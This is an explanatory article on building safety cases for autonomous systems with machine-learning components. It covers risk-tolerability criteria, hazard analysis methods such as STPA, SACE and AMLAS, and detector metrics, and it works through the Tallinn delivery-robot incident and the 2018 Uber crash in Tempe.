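# Hazard requirements and reliance on machine-learning components in the safety case of an autonomous system

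## Safety cases, hazards and machine-learning components

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) note in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that nuclear power, railways, defence and air-traffic control have used safety cases for years. Autonomous vehicles, aircraft and robots now need them too, but these systems pose a difficulty that older ones did not, because part of their behaviour comes from machine learning (ML). Engineers fit an ML model to examples of a task instead of writing out the rules for it.

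The organisation that builds or operates the system normally writes the safety case, and independent assessors and certification authorities judge it. This division of labour became part of international rules for road vehicles on 24 June 2026, when a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the regulation as built around a safety-case approach. Manufacturers must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Each country decides how much of the regulation to adopt into its own law, as NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, explained in *Proposal for a New United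 Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

The new rules give assessors a harder job than checking test scores. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Assessors still run tests, but a proposal for the accompanying guidance, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would let them consider the claims in the manufacturer's safety case when choosing scenarios.

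### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that something is true of the system or part of it. Evidence is the factual material that supports the claim, such as test results, analyses, design documents and records of earlier use. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Engineers most easily leave this part unwritten, but without it, even a large set of test reports does not explain why those tests are enough.

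Two notations for drawing this structure are in common use. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) has the three elements its name lists. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which came out of the University of York in the early 1990s, has near equivalents under other names: a claim is a "goal", the reasoning step is a "strategy", and a reference to evidence is a "solution". An invented fragment for a delivery robot, with the GSN names in brackets, might read:

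- **Claim (goal):** On its approved streets, the robot does not enter a crossing while the pedestrian light is red.
- **Argument (strategy):** The robot could enter on red only by misreading the light or by failing to act on a correct reading, so the case deals with each cause separately.
- **Evidence (solution):** Test results for the light detector, and a review of the code that holds the robot at the kerb.

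Writing the reasoning out in this notation is mainly meant to make it easier to challenge. A reviewer might object that the argument has missed a cause, because a robot that has lost track of its position may not detect that it is at a crossing. A recorded doubt like this is called a defeater. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from SCSC, a British association of safety engineers, states explicitly that using GSN does not establish the truth of an argument. The diagram shows what its author asserts, and readers have to decide whether to believe it.

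GSN also has symbols for the context in which a claim holds, for justifications, and for assumptions, which SCSC defines as statements left unsubstantiated on purpose. It forbids loops, so that no claim can support itself, even indirectly. CAE is stricter about the reasoning steps. Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019), in *Disruptive innovations and disruptive assurance*, list five permitted kinds, drawn from a study of real safety cases:

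- *Concretion* makes a vague claim precise, for example by replacing "the robot is adequately safe" with a statement about red lights.
- *Decomposition* splits a claim into parts, as the fragment above does with causes.
- *Substitution* moves a claim from one object to an equivalent one, say from the prototype that engineers tested to the robot on sale.
- *Calculation or proof* derives a value in the claim.
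- *Evidence incorporation* attaches the evidence at the bottom.

Each step can fail. The substitution above, for example, fails if the robot on sale has a different camera. CAE therefore lets the author add a "side claim", which states why the step is valid and needs its own support. In their template arguments for autonomous systems, written for the British defence laboratory Dstl, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) often leave side claims out of the diagrams for brevity, but they say a real application would have to spell them out.

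### Hazard, harm and risk

*Ensuring Safe Physical AI in Urban Mobility via Hazard-Informed Synthesized Envelopes* (2026) describes delivery robots as small electric machines that carry groceries and takeaway meals along pavements at walking pace, using cameras, satellite positioning and laser ranging. At about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026, one entered a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn against a red light. A bus driver braked sharply and standing passengers fell. Up to nine people were injured, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). The operator, Starship Technologies, said the robot misread the signal because of night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up, according to *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing* in The Machine Record, an incident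 database.

The harm here is the passengers' injuries. The hazard is the system condition that made them possible, namely a robot in the roadway while traffic has right of way. The misread signal is a cause of the hazard. All the reported injuries were inside the bus, so an analysis that considered only people the robot might run into would have missed them.

The line between a hazard and its causes is partly a matter of choice. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses the word "hazard" more broadly, for anything that can cause adverse effects, such as water on a staircase. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) points out that almost any hazard has a more remote cause that could be called the "true" hazard. With a store of flammable liquid, for example, the hazard could be the storage or the liquid. HSE recommends choosing the level that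 best helps in finding control measures. For the robot, "an illuminated advertisement near a signal" is too remote, since removing one advertisement leaves every other source of confusion in place. "Robot in the roadway against the light" covers all of them, including the ones nobody has thought of yet.

Risk combines how likely a hazard is to cause harm with how bad the harm would be. A robot that crosses an empty street on a red light presents the same hazard as one that does so in rush-hour traffic, but the risk is much lower.

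### How much risk is tolerable

No moving machine has zero risk, so a safety case needs some standard of "safe enough". HSE sorts risks into three regions. Unacceptable risks are ruled out whatever the benefits, except in exceptional circumstances. Broadly acceptable risks are so low that people treat them as trivial in daily life. Tolerable risks lie between the two, and society will live with them in return for some benefit, as long as somebody is controlling them properly. A risk can therefore be tolerable even if some of the people exposed to it would not happily agree to it.

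HSE gives rough boundaries for the risk of death. The risk imposed on a member of the public should not exceed 1 in 10,000 a year (1 in 1,000 for workers), and a risk below 1 in a million a year counts as broadly acceptable. In a city of 400,000 people, one would expect 40 deaths a year if everyone were exposed at the upper limit for the public, and two deaths every five years if everyone were exposed at the lower boundary. The upper limit is not a target, and HSE notes that actual risks to the public are usually far below it. HSE also calls the figures guidelines rather than rigid benchmarks, and it did not write them for robots.

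Within the tolerable region, British practice requires the risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test goes back to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that the responsible organisation must adopt a safety measure unless it can show that the cost, trouble and time would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Spending £1m would clearly be grossly disproportionate if it only spared five employees bruised knees, but not if it prevented an explosion that could kill 150 people. A measure can therefore be required even when it costs more than its benefits are worth, and the larger the risk, the further costs must exceed benefits before the organisation can refuse.

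An inspector usually settles the matter by comparing what the organisation does with established good practice. For a new technology there may be none, so HSE advises following existing good practice as far as it applies, asking what more could be done, and assessing each further measure from first principles. For instance, a robot company might have to consider whether a remote operator should confirm every crossing of a busy road. HSE has been reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors since at least June 2025, when it also said it did not intend to change the principles of its tolerability framework.

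ALARP is a British test. The UN regulation's "no unreasonable risk" and its comparison with a competent human driver are different standards, and a system could meet one while failing another. A robot might cross roads more safely than most pedestrians and still fail ALARP because its operator passed up a cheap improvement.

All such judgements hold only for stated conditions. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the system may operate, including places, speeds, weather, hours and traffic. A regulation on driver assistance published on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, notes that an automated driving system is by definition able to manage every driving situation reasonably expected within its domain without further driver input. A narrower domain is therefore easier to defend. After the Tallinn collision, Starship rerouted its robots away from the junction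 while it investigated, which in effect removed one place from the domain without changing the robot.

### How engineers make an ML component

An ML component is a trained model together with the processing that prepares its input and interprets its output. The kind that matters most for perception comes from supervised learning. Engineers collect many examples, each a pair (*x*, *y*), where *x* might be a camera image and *y* the label "red" or "green" that a person has given it. They assume that some unknown function *f* links the two, so that *y* = *f*(*x*), and look for a function *h* that comes close to *f*. Training adjusts the numerical parameters of *h*, often millions of them, to minimise a "loss", which measures how far the model's outputs are from the correct ones. The engineers then test the model on examples that they kept out of training. These results matter more than the training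 results, because a model that has only memorised its examples can do well in training and still fail on the street. Good performance on unseen inputs is called generalisation.

A detector usually has to find objects as well as label them. Paterson and colleagues describe a road-sign detector that first draws a box around each object in the image and then classifies what is inside the box. Either stage can fail. The detector might miss a stop sign, so that the car enters a junction at speed, or confuse a 30 mph sign with a 60 mph sign. It might also read a sign correctly but get its position wrong. A car on a motorway could then brake for a sign meant only for traffic leaving at the next exit, and cause a crash.

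Developers build a conventional component to a specification, but for an ML component the training data stand in for much of the specification. Developers can write down the rule "if the light is red, wait", and a reviewer can check the code against it. But nobody can define in pixel values what a red light looks like at dusk, in rain, or beside a glowing advertisement, so the training examples have to convey it. If they include no signals next to advertisements, the specification is incomplete, and there is no document in which a reviewer could see what is missing.

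The other feature is that correct behaviour on tested inputs does not guarantee correct behaviour on others. A single high-definition video frame consists of more than six million numbers. If each can take 256 values, the number of possible frames has about 15 million digits. Most of those frames are noise, but nobody can list the rest. Researchers have tried to get beyond individual test images by proving "pointwise robustness", meaning that the model's answer stays the same for every input within a small neighbourhood of a tested one. Bloomfield and colleagues, in their 2019 article, see little reassurance in this, because the choice of neighbourhood is arbitrary, the usual mathematical measure of distance between images is a poor guide to what people see, and nobody can predict all the future inputs that would need neighbourhoods. An attacker can also make changes too large for a small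 neighbourhood to include, such as covering up a stop sign.

Testing cannot cover every possible input to conventional software or to an ML component. With conventional software, a reviewer can often reason about untested cases from the code and its specification, but a reviewer cannot do this from a model's millions of fitted parameters. ML components can also contain ordinary bugs. When Bloomfield and colleagues ran standard code-analysis tools on YOLO, a widely used open-source vision program, they found memory leaks and unchecked operations, some of which could load wrong but plausible-looking parameters into the model.

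### Measuring how often a detector is right

Suppose a robot waiting at a kerb uses a detector to find approaching vehicles. Its engineers test the detector on 1,000 images, 100 of which show an approaching vehicle. The figures are invented.

| | Vehicle approaching | No vehicle approaching |
|---|---|---|
| Detector output "vehicle" | 90 true positives | 20 false positives |
| Detector output "clear" | 10 false negatives | 880 true negatives |

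Recall is the share of real vehicles that the detector finds, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of its "vehicle" outputs that are correct, here 90 out of 110, or about 82%. Overall accuracy is 97%, but this figure is less informative than either, because a detector that always output "clear" would have 90% accuracy on the same images with a recall of zero.

For this robot, a false negative is the dangerous error because the robot may move out in front of a car, while a false positive usually only makes it wait a few seconds. The engineers can trade one error for the other, since most detectors produce a score, and lowering the score needed for the output "vehicle" raises recall but usually causes more false positives. How far they should lower it depends on the hazard, because on a motorway, braking for a vehicle that does not exist is dangerous too.

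The same detector's precision also changes with its surroundings. On a quiet street, where only 10 images in 1,000 contain a vehicle, this detector would find 9 of them and raise about 22 false alarms, so its precision would drop from 82% to about 29%. Recall is less sensitive to how common vehicles are, but it can also fall sharply if the vehicles look different, for example at night. Either figure therefore means little in a safety case unless the case describes the images used to measure it and how well they match the operational design domain.

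None of these figures measures risk. An assessor cannot work out from a recall of 90% on single images how often the robot will roll out in front of a bus, or whether that frequency is tolerable. Whoever writes the safety case has to answer two questions that model tests alone cannot settle. The first is what the whole system must do or avoid for its hazards to stay tolerable. The second is how far the conclusion that the system is safe may rest on the ML component, rather than on conventional software, hardware, procedures or people.

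## Specifying the hazard requirements of an autonomous system

A hazard requirement is a safety requirement on the whole system that engineers can trace to a particular hazard. For the delivery robot, one might be "The robot shall not be in the roadway while vehicles have right of way." This requirement doesn't mention a camera or a model, so it applies whatever causes the hazard. To develop a set of hazard requirements, engineers have to identify the hazards, decide how much risk may remain, and check that a system meeting every requirement would keep the risk within that limit.

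### Finding hazards when nothing is broken

Functional hazard assessment comes from civil aviation. Analysts list the system's intended functions and ask what would happen if each one stopped working, gave a wrong result or acted when it shouldn't. They rate each effect on a scale, which in aviation runs from no safety effect to catastrophic. Carmakers use a similar process under ISO 26262, the standard for faults in vehicle electronics. They combine each operating situation with a malfunction and rate the pair. According to *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018), experts do this work in ordinary language.

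For the robot in Tallinn, the function would be "decide when to cross" and the wrong result would be "cross while traffic has right of way". The rating is useful even if nothing is broken, because it records how bad the hazard is, for whom and in which situation. However, analysts can miss the cause of such a hazard because they look for faults, such as a dead camera or a crashed program, and by Starship's account the robot had only misread a signal.

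*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) makes the objection more general: the older methods suited simple systems, but in complex ones hazards can also come from the way components interact. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, therefore starts from control instead of failure. It has four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
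2. Draw the control structure: who or what commands what, and what information comes back. People belong in this drawing too.
3. Go through each command and find the circumstances in which it would be unsafe. These are the "unsafe control actions".
4. For each one, work out causal scenarios, meaning stories of how the system could come to issue that command.

For the robot's command "start crossing", the third step might give the following.

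| How the command can be unsafe | At the crossing |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The robot has paused on a traffic island that is too small for it and does not move on |
| Given when it creates a hazard | The robot starts while vehicles have a green light |
| Given too early or too late | The robot starts in the last second of its own green light |
| Ended too soon or kept up too long | The robot stops halfway across |

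STPA is best at finding hazards like the late start. The camera works, the model reads the green light correctly and the wheels turn as they should, but the robot is still in the road when the light changes because it has no information about the time left on the signal. Reversing the entry gives the requirement that the robot shall not start unless it can finish crossing before the light changes.

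Analysts can make the third step more systematic by listing every combination of a context and a control action, as *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2021) does. It marks the combinations that could take the patient into a hazardous state, then lists, for each dangerous context, the actions that would still lead back to safety. The number of combinations grows quickly, and five yes-or-no facts about a crossing with four possible commands already make 128.

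A causal scenario such as "the robot's reading of the light is wrong" does not specify when that happens. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, addresses this gap. It covers foreseeable misuse and functional insufficiencies, which are hazard causes where nothing is broken but the specification or performance is inadequate. Engineers look for "triggering conditions", the circumstances that turn an insufficiency into dangerous behaviour, such as the lighting and the advertisement that Starship blamed in Tallinn. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes four groups of scenarios: known safe, known unsafe, unknown safe and unknown unsafe. Engineers use simulation, road tests and field data to find unknown unsafe scenarios, then change the system or its domain to make them safe.

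An analysis of malfunctions alone can miss the need for a safety requirement. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), a paper by four Qualcomm engineers, considers a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable motorways. The perception software might wrongly judge a road suitable. Under ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, this hazard received no integrity level, the grade that sets how rigorously engineers must develop a function, because the driver remains responsible. Under ISO 21448, the same hazard could cause severe injuries and needed further assessment, which led to a requirement for diverse sensing to confirm that the car was within the conditions the feature was designed for. The example assumes that the remaining risk was too high, so it shows a gap between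 the two procedures but does not measure how dangerous such features are.

The methods overlap, and engineers in aerospace and the car industry use STPA to look for faults as well as insufficiencies. But none of the methods can replace the others. STPA has no built-in scale of severity, and engineers searching for triggering conditions could test the robot's light detector extensively without noticing that the robot starts too late.

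### From operating context to requirements: the SACE process

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) includes this kind of analysis in an eight-stage process from the University of York. The first four stages lead from an idea for a system to requirements on its parts.

Stage 1 defines the operating context, which covers what the system does by itself, where it does it, and the scenarios it will meet there. The right level of detail is hard to judge. An office description that lists only "walls" doesn't identify glass ones, which laser ranging may not detect, and for a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, "people" doesn't distinguish adults from children. But every added distinction multiplies the combinations to analyse. The dangerous mistake is to miss a scenario inside the approved domain, because no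 one will have designed a protection against it. Reviewers can look for missed scenarios by comparing the list with field data.

In stage 2, the engineers break each scenario into steps and examine each point where the system makes a decision. They consider each combination of the real state of the world, the system's estimate of it and the available options. Suppose an object is in a robot's path. If the robot has detected the object, continuing at the same speed ends in a collision, steering round it is safe, and stopping may block someone's way. If the robot has missed the object, continuing still ends in a collision, but the robot can't choose to steer round it. False alarms can also be dangerous, since a car that stops at a roundabout for a cyclist who is not there may be hit from behind.

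The resulting hazardous scenario always consists of what the system is doing, the state of the environment, and the decision. For the robot it is "following a planned path, with a static object on the path, and the robot keeps its speed and direction". Hawkins and colleagues leave out the robot's estimate because they treat a wrong estimate as a possible cause of the hazard, not as part of it. If the scenario said "fails to detect an object", better detection would seem to solve the problem, and the requirement would not cover a robot that detected the object and drove into it anyway.

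Stage 3 produces the "safe operating concept", which contains a definition of "sufficiently safe", requirements on the behaviour of the whole system, and, where necessary, a reduced operating domain for when something has gone wrong. For example, a passenger shuttle that loses its long-range sensors might continue at low speed to a place where people can get off. The requirements describe behaviour visible from outside. To prevent rear-end collisions, for instance, the car must keep enough distance to react if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly, but the requirements do not yet specify anything about the car's own brakes.

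Stage 4 passes each requirement down through the design, one tier at a time. The distance requirement shows how. Suppose both vehicles travel at speed *v*, the car takes time *t* to react, and the car and the vehicle in front can slow down at rates *b* and *B*. If the vehicle in front brakes at least as hard as the car can, the smallest safe gap is:

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*b* − *v*²/2*B*

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a reaction time of one second and braking rates of 6 and 8 metres per second squared, the gap is about 28 metres. If worn tyres reduce the car's own braking from 6 to 4, the gap becomes 45 metres. These figures are invented for illustration. At the next tier, the brake designers get a minimum value for *b*, and the engineers responsible for sensing and planning have to divide the one second between them. If a bought-in sensor is too slow, the design or the other shares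 must change, and someone has to show that the car still keeps its distance. Hawkins and colleagues insist that every link between an upper and a lower requirement include an explanation of why the lower one preserves the intent. For a learned component, the work then continues under a companion method called AMLAS.

*Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) adapts the process to trains and moves it earlier, so that developers have a safe operating concept before they spend heavily on a design. It describes SACE as suited to complex but known domains, which points to a limit. SACE encourages developers to show that their simulations cover enough scenarios, but *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* notes that it offers little guidance on how to do so. SACE also doesn't define "sufficiently safe", so the user has to supply a definition for stage 3.

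### How safe is enough, and four answers that can conflict

Abbaspour and colleagues list four principles on which developers can base an acceptance criterion under ISO 21448. The first is the British ALARP rule, with its test of gross disproportion. The second, known by its French initials GAMAB, requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the existing one. The third, a positive risk balance, allows a system to introduce new risks if it prevents more harm than it causes. The fourth, minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, children and young teenagers. European railway engineers put this rate at 2 deaths per 10,000 people a year and allow any one technical system to add at most a twentieth of it, or 10 deaths per million people a year.

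Suppose a town of 100,000 people wants to replace its staffed minibuses with autonomous shuttles. The minibuses cause 0.2 deaths a year on average, and the shuttles would cause 0.3. But the shuttles would run more often, so some people would leave their cars at home, which would prevent 0.4 deaths a year. The operator could reduce the shuttles' figure to 0.25 at almost no cost by lowering their speed near schools, but it has not done so. The figures are invented.

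| Principle | What it compares | Verdict on the shuttles |
|---|---|---|
| ALARP | Remaining measures against their cost | Not acceptable until the operator lowers the speed |
| GAMAB | 0.3 deaths against 0.2 for the minibuses | Not acceptable, even at 0.25 |
| Positive risk balance | 0.3 deaths added, 0.6 removed | Acceptable |
| MEM | 3 in a million per person against a limit of 10 | Acceptable |

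The MEM result depends on averaging over the whole town. If 0.2 of the 0.3 deaths fell on 5,000 people living along the route, their risk would be 40 in a million, four times the limit. The positive risk balance would not change, because it includes only totals. Better engineering data would not remove these disagreements, which are about what to compare and whether a benefit to drivers can make up for a risk to people on the pavement.

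There is no settled way to choose a criterion for acceptable risk. Wagner and Carlan point out in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (2024) that ISO 21448 allows the criterion to be quantitative or qualitative, and that what counts as unreasonable risk depends on how much risk the organisation is willing to accept. The UK Law Commission asked the public whether a self-driving car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no accidents through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Hawkins and colleagues report that none of the three options won a majority. They also mention a proposal to judge cars in specific scenarios instead of on average, which should help spread the risk more fairly.

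A positive risk balance is also difficult to prove before deployment, because the necessary evidence, mainly crash records, builds up only afterwards. Wagner and Carlan suggest relying at first on testing, engineering rigour, safety culture and feedback from operation. That may be the only way to put a first vehicle on the road, but it provides only grounds for expecting a positive risk balance. A safety case ought to state whether the balance has been proved or is only expected.

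### Three tests for a set of requirements

In their templates for Dstl, Bloomfield and colleagues say that a set of requirements must be well-defined, complete and valid. Well-defined requirements are, among other things, unambiguous, testable and feasible. A complete set addresses every applicable safety issue, including those from law and policy. A valid set would reduce the risk to a level that is tolerable and ALARP. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that these criteria overlap, but a set can meet two of them and fail the third.

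The requirement "The robot shall never put any road user in danger" is not well-defined, even though it covers every hazard and a robot that obeyed it would be safe. No test could show that a robot complies, and probably only a parked robot would. Such wording is hard to avoid for autonomous systems because engineers cannot formally describe everything a robot may see, so system requirements tend to use phrases like "always yield to traffic on the left". In *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) give even the ordinary noun "pedestrian" as an example of a concept that nobody can fully specify. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend setting a threshold of acceptable performance as clearly as possible and justifying any shortfall.

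Suppose the robot's requirements set exact limits on its speed and distance near pedestrians, and these limits are strict enough to keep pedestrians safe. The requirements are well-defined, and valid for the hazards they cover, but they are incomplete because they do not protect passengers in a bus that brakes for the robot. Designers of an ordinary vehicle can leave many unusual situations to the driver. An autonomous system has no driver, so someone has to anticipate these situations. An analyst can comply with every standard and still miss a hazard. In 2021 Bloomfield and colleagues found few standards for autonomous and learning systems, and those few were largely untried. ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, has been published since.

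A set of hazard requirements is not valid if its assumptions are wrong. Suppose a robot takes six seconds to cross a 10-metre road without traffic lights, moving at 6 km/h, and is required not to start if a vehicle is within 50 metres. This requirement is precise, testable and aimed at the right hazard, but it assumes that cars travel no faster than 30 km/h. At that speed, a car takes six seconds to cover 50 metres, which gives the robot just enough time to cross. At 50 km/h, the car arrives after 3.6 seconds, while the robot is in the middle of the road. Assumptions about people are especially unreliable for autonomous systems, because people may behave differently once they know that no human is driving. Bloomfield and colleagues say that a safety case should record and review the assumption that pedestrians always use crossings. They add that the public may tolerate less risk from an autonomous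 system than from a traditional one. Where developers cannot show that the risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), the templates suggest a limited deployment to gain confidence, or no deployment.

### The Uber collision in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. Shahbeigi and Hawkins call the crash one of the most notable cases of a failure in safety requirements. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

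The software's rules for predicting the movement of other road users amounted to requirements. It assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the "goal" of continuing along the lane. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal, so the software did not predict jaywalking by default. It could predict that such a pedestrian would cross only from their movement, and only while it continued to classify them as a pedestrian. It treated objects of unknown type as stationary. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions.

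The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, switched between the two several times, and later classified her as a bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian. With each change it lost the history that would have shown her moving steadily across the road, and it treated her as either stationary or travelling along the next lane. At 1.5 seconds before impact it classified her as a stationary unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds it predicted that she would be fully in the car's path, and it could no longer steer around her.

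A rough calculation shows that the car could have stopped in time if the software had predicted the pedestrian's path correctly when it first classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, and had reacted without delay. She was then about 50 metres away. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and could increase its braking by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph. At 1.2 seconds before impact, she was about 22 metres away, too close for the car to stop within those limits.

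In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second because Uber was worried about false alarms, and it gave the operator no alert during that second. If maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, the software would not brake hard just to reduce the force of impact. Instead, it would sound an alert and begin to slow down gently, which in the crash happened 0.2 seconds before impact. These rules had exact, testable thresholds, but they were valid only if the person in the driver's seat was watching the road.

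She was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The requirements alone are therefore not to blame. But Uber had reason to doubt its assumption. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, although it seldom checked the videos, and in autumn 2017 it had cut the crew of each car from two to one. NTSB listed inadequate risk assessment and ineffective oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

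The missing expectation about pedestrians is harder to excuse as an unknown, because Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and operators said they met jaywalkers. Uber had also trained operators to handle jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course. Under ISO 21448, a jaywalking pedestrian was therefore a known unsafe scenario. NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid radar interference, without replacing all of its functions.

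After the crash, Uber changed its software to include crossing away from a crosswalk among pedestrians' possible goals, keep an object's history when its classification changed, and remove the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber ran the simulation itself and had changed the software with this crash in mind, which weakens the evidence. Uber also narrowed the operating domain from 45 mph on an 11-mile loop to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. At 25 mph, a car can stop in about 11 metres with the same maximum braking and the more abrupt build-up of braking that Uber now allowed.

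## Turning a system requirement into a requirement on the ML component

A hazard requirement such as "The robot shall not be in the roadway while vehicles have right of way" doesn't tell the people who train the robot's traffic-light detector what to measure. They need to know how often the detector may misread a signal, from what distance and in what lighting conditions. AMLAS, the companion to SACE for learned components, covers how to derive such component requirements from system requirements in the first two of its six stages.

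### Allocating a requirement to the component

Engineers first describe the component's role, its inputs and outputs, the rest of the system and the environment. They then decide which system requirements the component must help meet. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. When the car is 50 metres away, its object detector must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position. This requirement contains no ML technique or metric, so it would apply equally to a hand-programmed detector.

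How much the ML component has to achieve depends on the rest of the system. If a conventional sensor can also detect pedestrians, the requirement on the component may be less demanding. It may also be less demanding if a person checks the output, as a clinician may do in cancer screening, but engineers then have to allow for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. AMLAS assumes the system requirements are right. If the hazard analysis overlooked passengers in a braking bus, a detector could meet all its requirements without protecting them.

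Paterson and colleagues work through a detector of stop signs. They start from the number of signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles, which could come from a comparison with a careful and competent human driver. Dividing by the number of signs the car is likely to pass gives the tolerable chance of missing any one of them. The camera takes many images of each sign, so the engineers also need to know how many correct detections the car needs before it brakes, and how much distance it needs to stop comfortably. The detector must then:

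- detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it;
- report a sign that does not exist in less than 1% of frames;
- place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

These figures make sense only together with the rest of the design. At 30 frames a second, a system with a false-alarm rate of 1% would falsely detect a stop sign about every three seconds. The car would be dangerous unless its decision software acted only on signs detected in several frames.

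### Hazards from accurate outputs

An ML component can contribute to a hazard without making an error. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) distinguishes four ways an output can be hazardous. "Accurate" means close to the truth or, for a model that learns from rewards, the action with the highest reward. "Expected" means that the engineers saw or anticipated this kind of output when they validated the model. The first three examples below are from the paper, and the last is invented.

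| | Accurate | With error |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected** | A lane-keeping system correctly measures its distance from old lane markings that no longer apply | Sensor errors that nobody allowed for make a lane boundary seem farther away than it is |
| **Unexpected** | A drone banks left to avoid an oncoming aircraft, as its rewards taught it, but the rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right | A delivery robot meets an unfamiliar type of signal and reads red as green |

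A limit on measurement error would not prevent the hazard from old lane markings, because the measured distances are correct. The engineers also need to require that the component ignore markings no longer in force. Measuring from an old marking could be called an error, but the model's output agrees with its training labels if the people who labelled the images marked every painted line as a lane boundary. The four modes are therefore more useful as prompts during analysis than for sorting incidents afterwards.

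Errors also differ in how much harm they can do. In the AMLAS guidance, Hawkins and colleagues note that misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph matters less than misreading it as 70 mph, although both count equally in a plain error rate. Smith and colleagues think developers will be able to prevent most expected failure modes through better data and training, but that systems will depend more on detection and recovery during operation for the unexpected ones.

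### Restating the requirement for a model

In the second stage of AMLAS, engineers turn each allocated requirement into at least two kinds of ML safety requirement. Performance requirements set limits on measurable quantities, such as the share of pedestrians the model detects. Robustness requirements cover inputs that resemble the training data but differ from it, for example because of rain or a failing sensor.

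For the pedestrian crossing, "correct position" becomes a requirement on the box that the model draws around a person. The box may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. Other examples in the guidance are an accuracy of at least 0.93 in identifying whether a person is present, and a robustness requirement that the model recognise people whatever their pose. The accuracy figure is a weak safeguard where pedestrians are rare, and the guidance warns against relying on a single measure.

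In the stop-sign example, Paterson and colleagues replace the three requirements on the detector with one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This metric combines recall, precision and how well the predicted boxes overlap the true ones, so a model could miss more signs but keep the same score by drawing its boxes more accurately. The metric also measures overlap in the image, whereas the corresponding original requirement was in metres on the road. Paterson and colleagues accept that the developer still has to show that a model scoring 0.90 meets all three original requirements, partly by calculating distances from the images.

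Their robustness requirement is that the model maintain this score across listed levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. This short list produces 1,728 combinations. The developer has to justify the choice of conditions as well as the test results.

AMLAS requires a written justification of the whole translation, including any part of the system requirement that could not become a requirement on the ML component. For example, a response-time limit depends on the computer that runs the model, so engineers cannot check it on the model alone and must return it to the system safety process. Experts can review the restated requirements to check that they preserve the original intent, or engineers can simulate a system that meets them and see what happens. If the simulated car still hits pedestrians, the requirements are wrong, and improving the model will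 not prevent the collisions.

How much a system requirement must be reworked for the model depends on how much of the system the model controls. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to models that learn by trial and error. In its simulation, one such model drives an entire delivery vehicle, which must not spend more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. This limit on the vehicle is already a limit on the model, so it doesn't need to be restated. If the model controlled only the steering, the vehicle's limit would only partly be a limit on the model.

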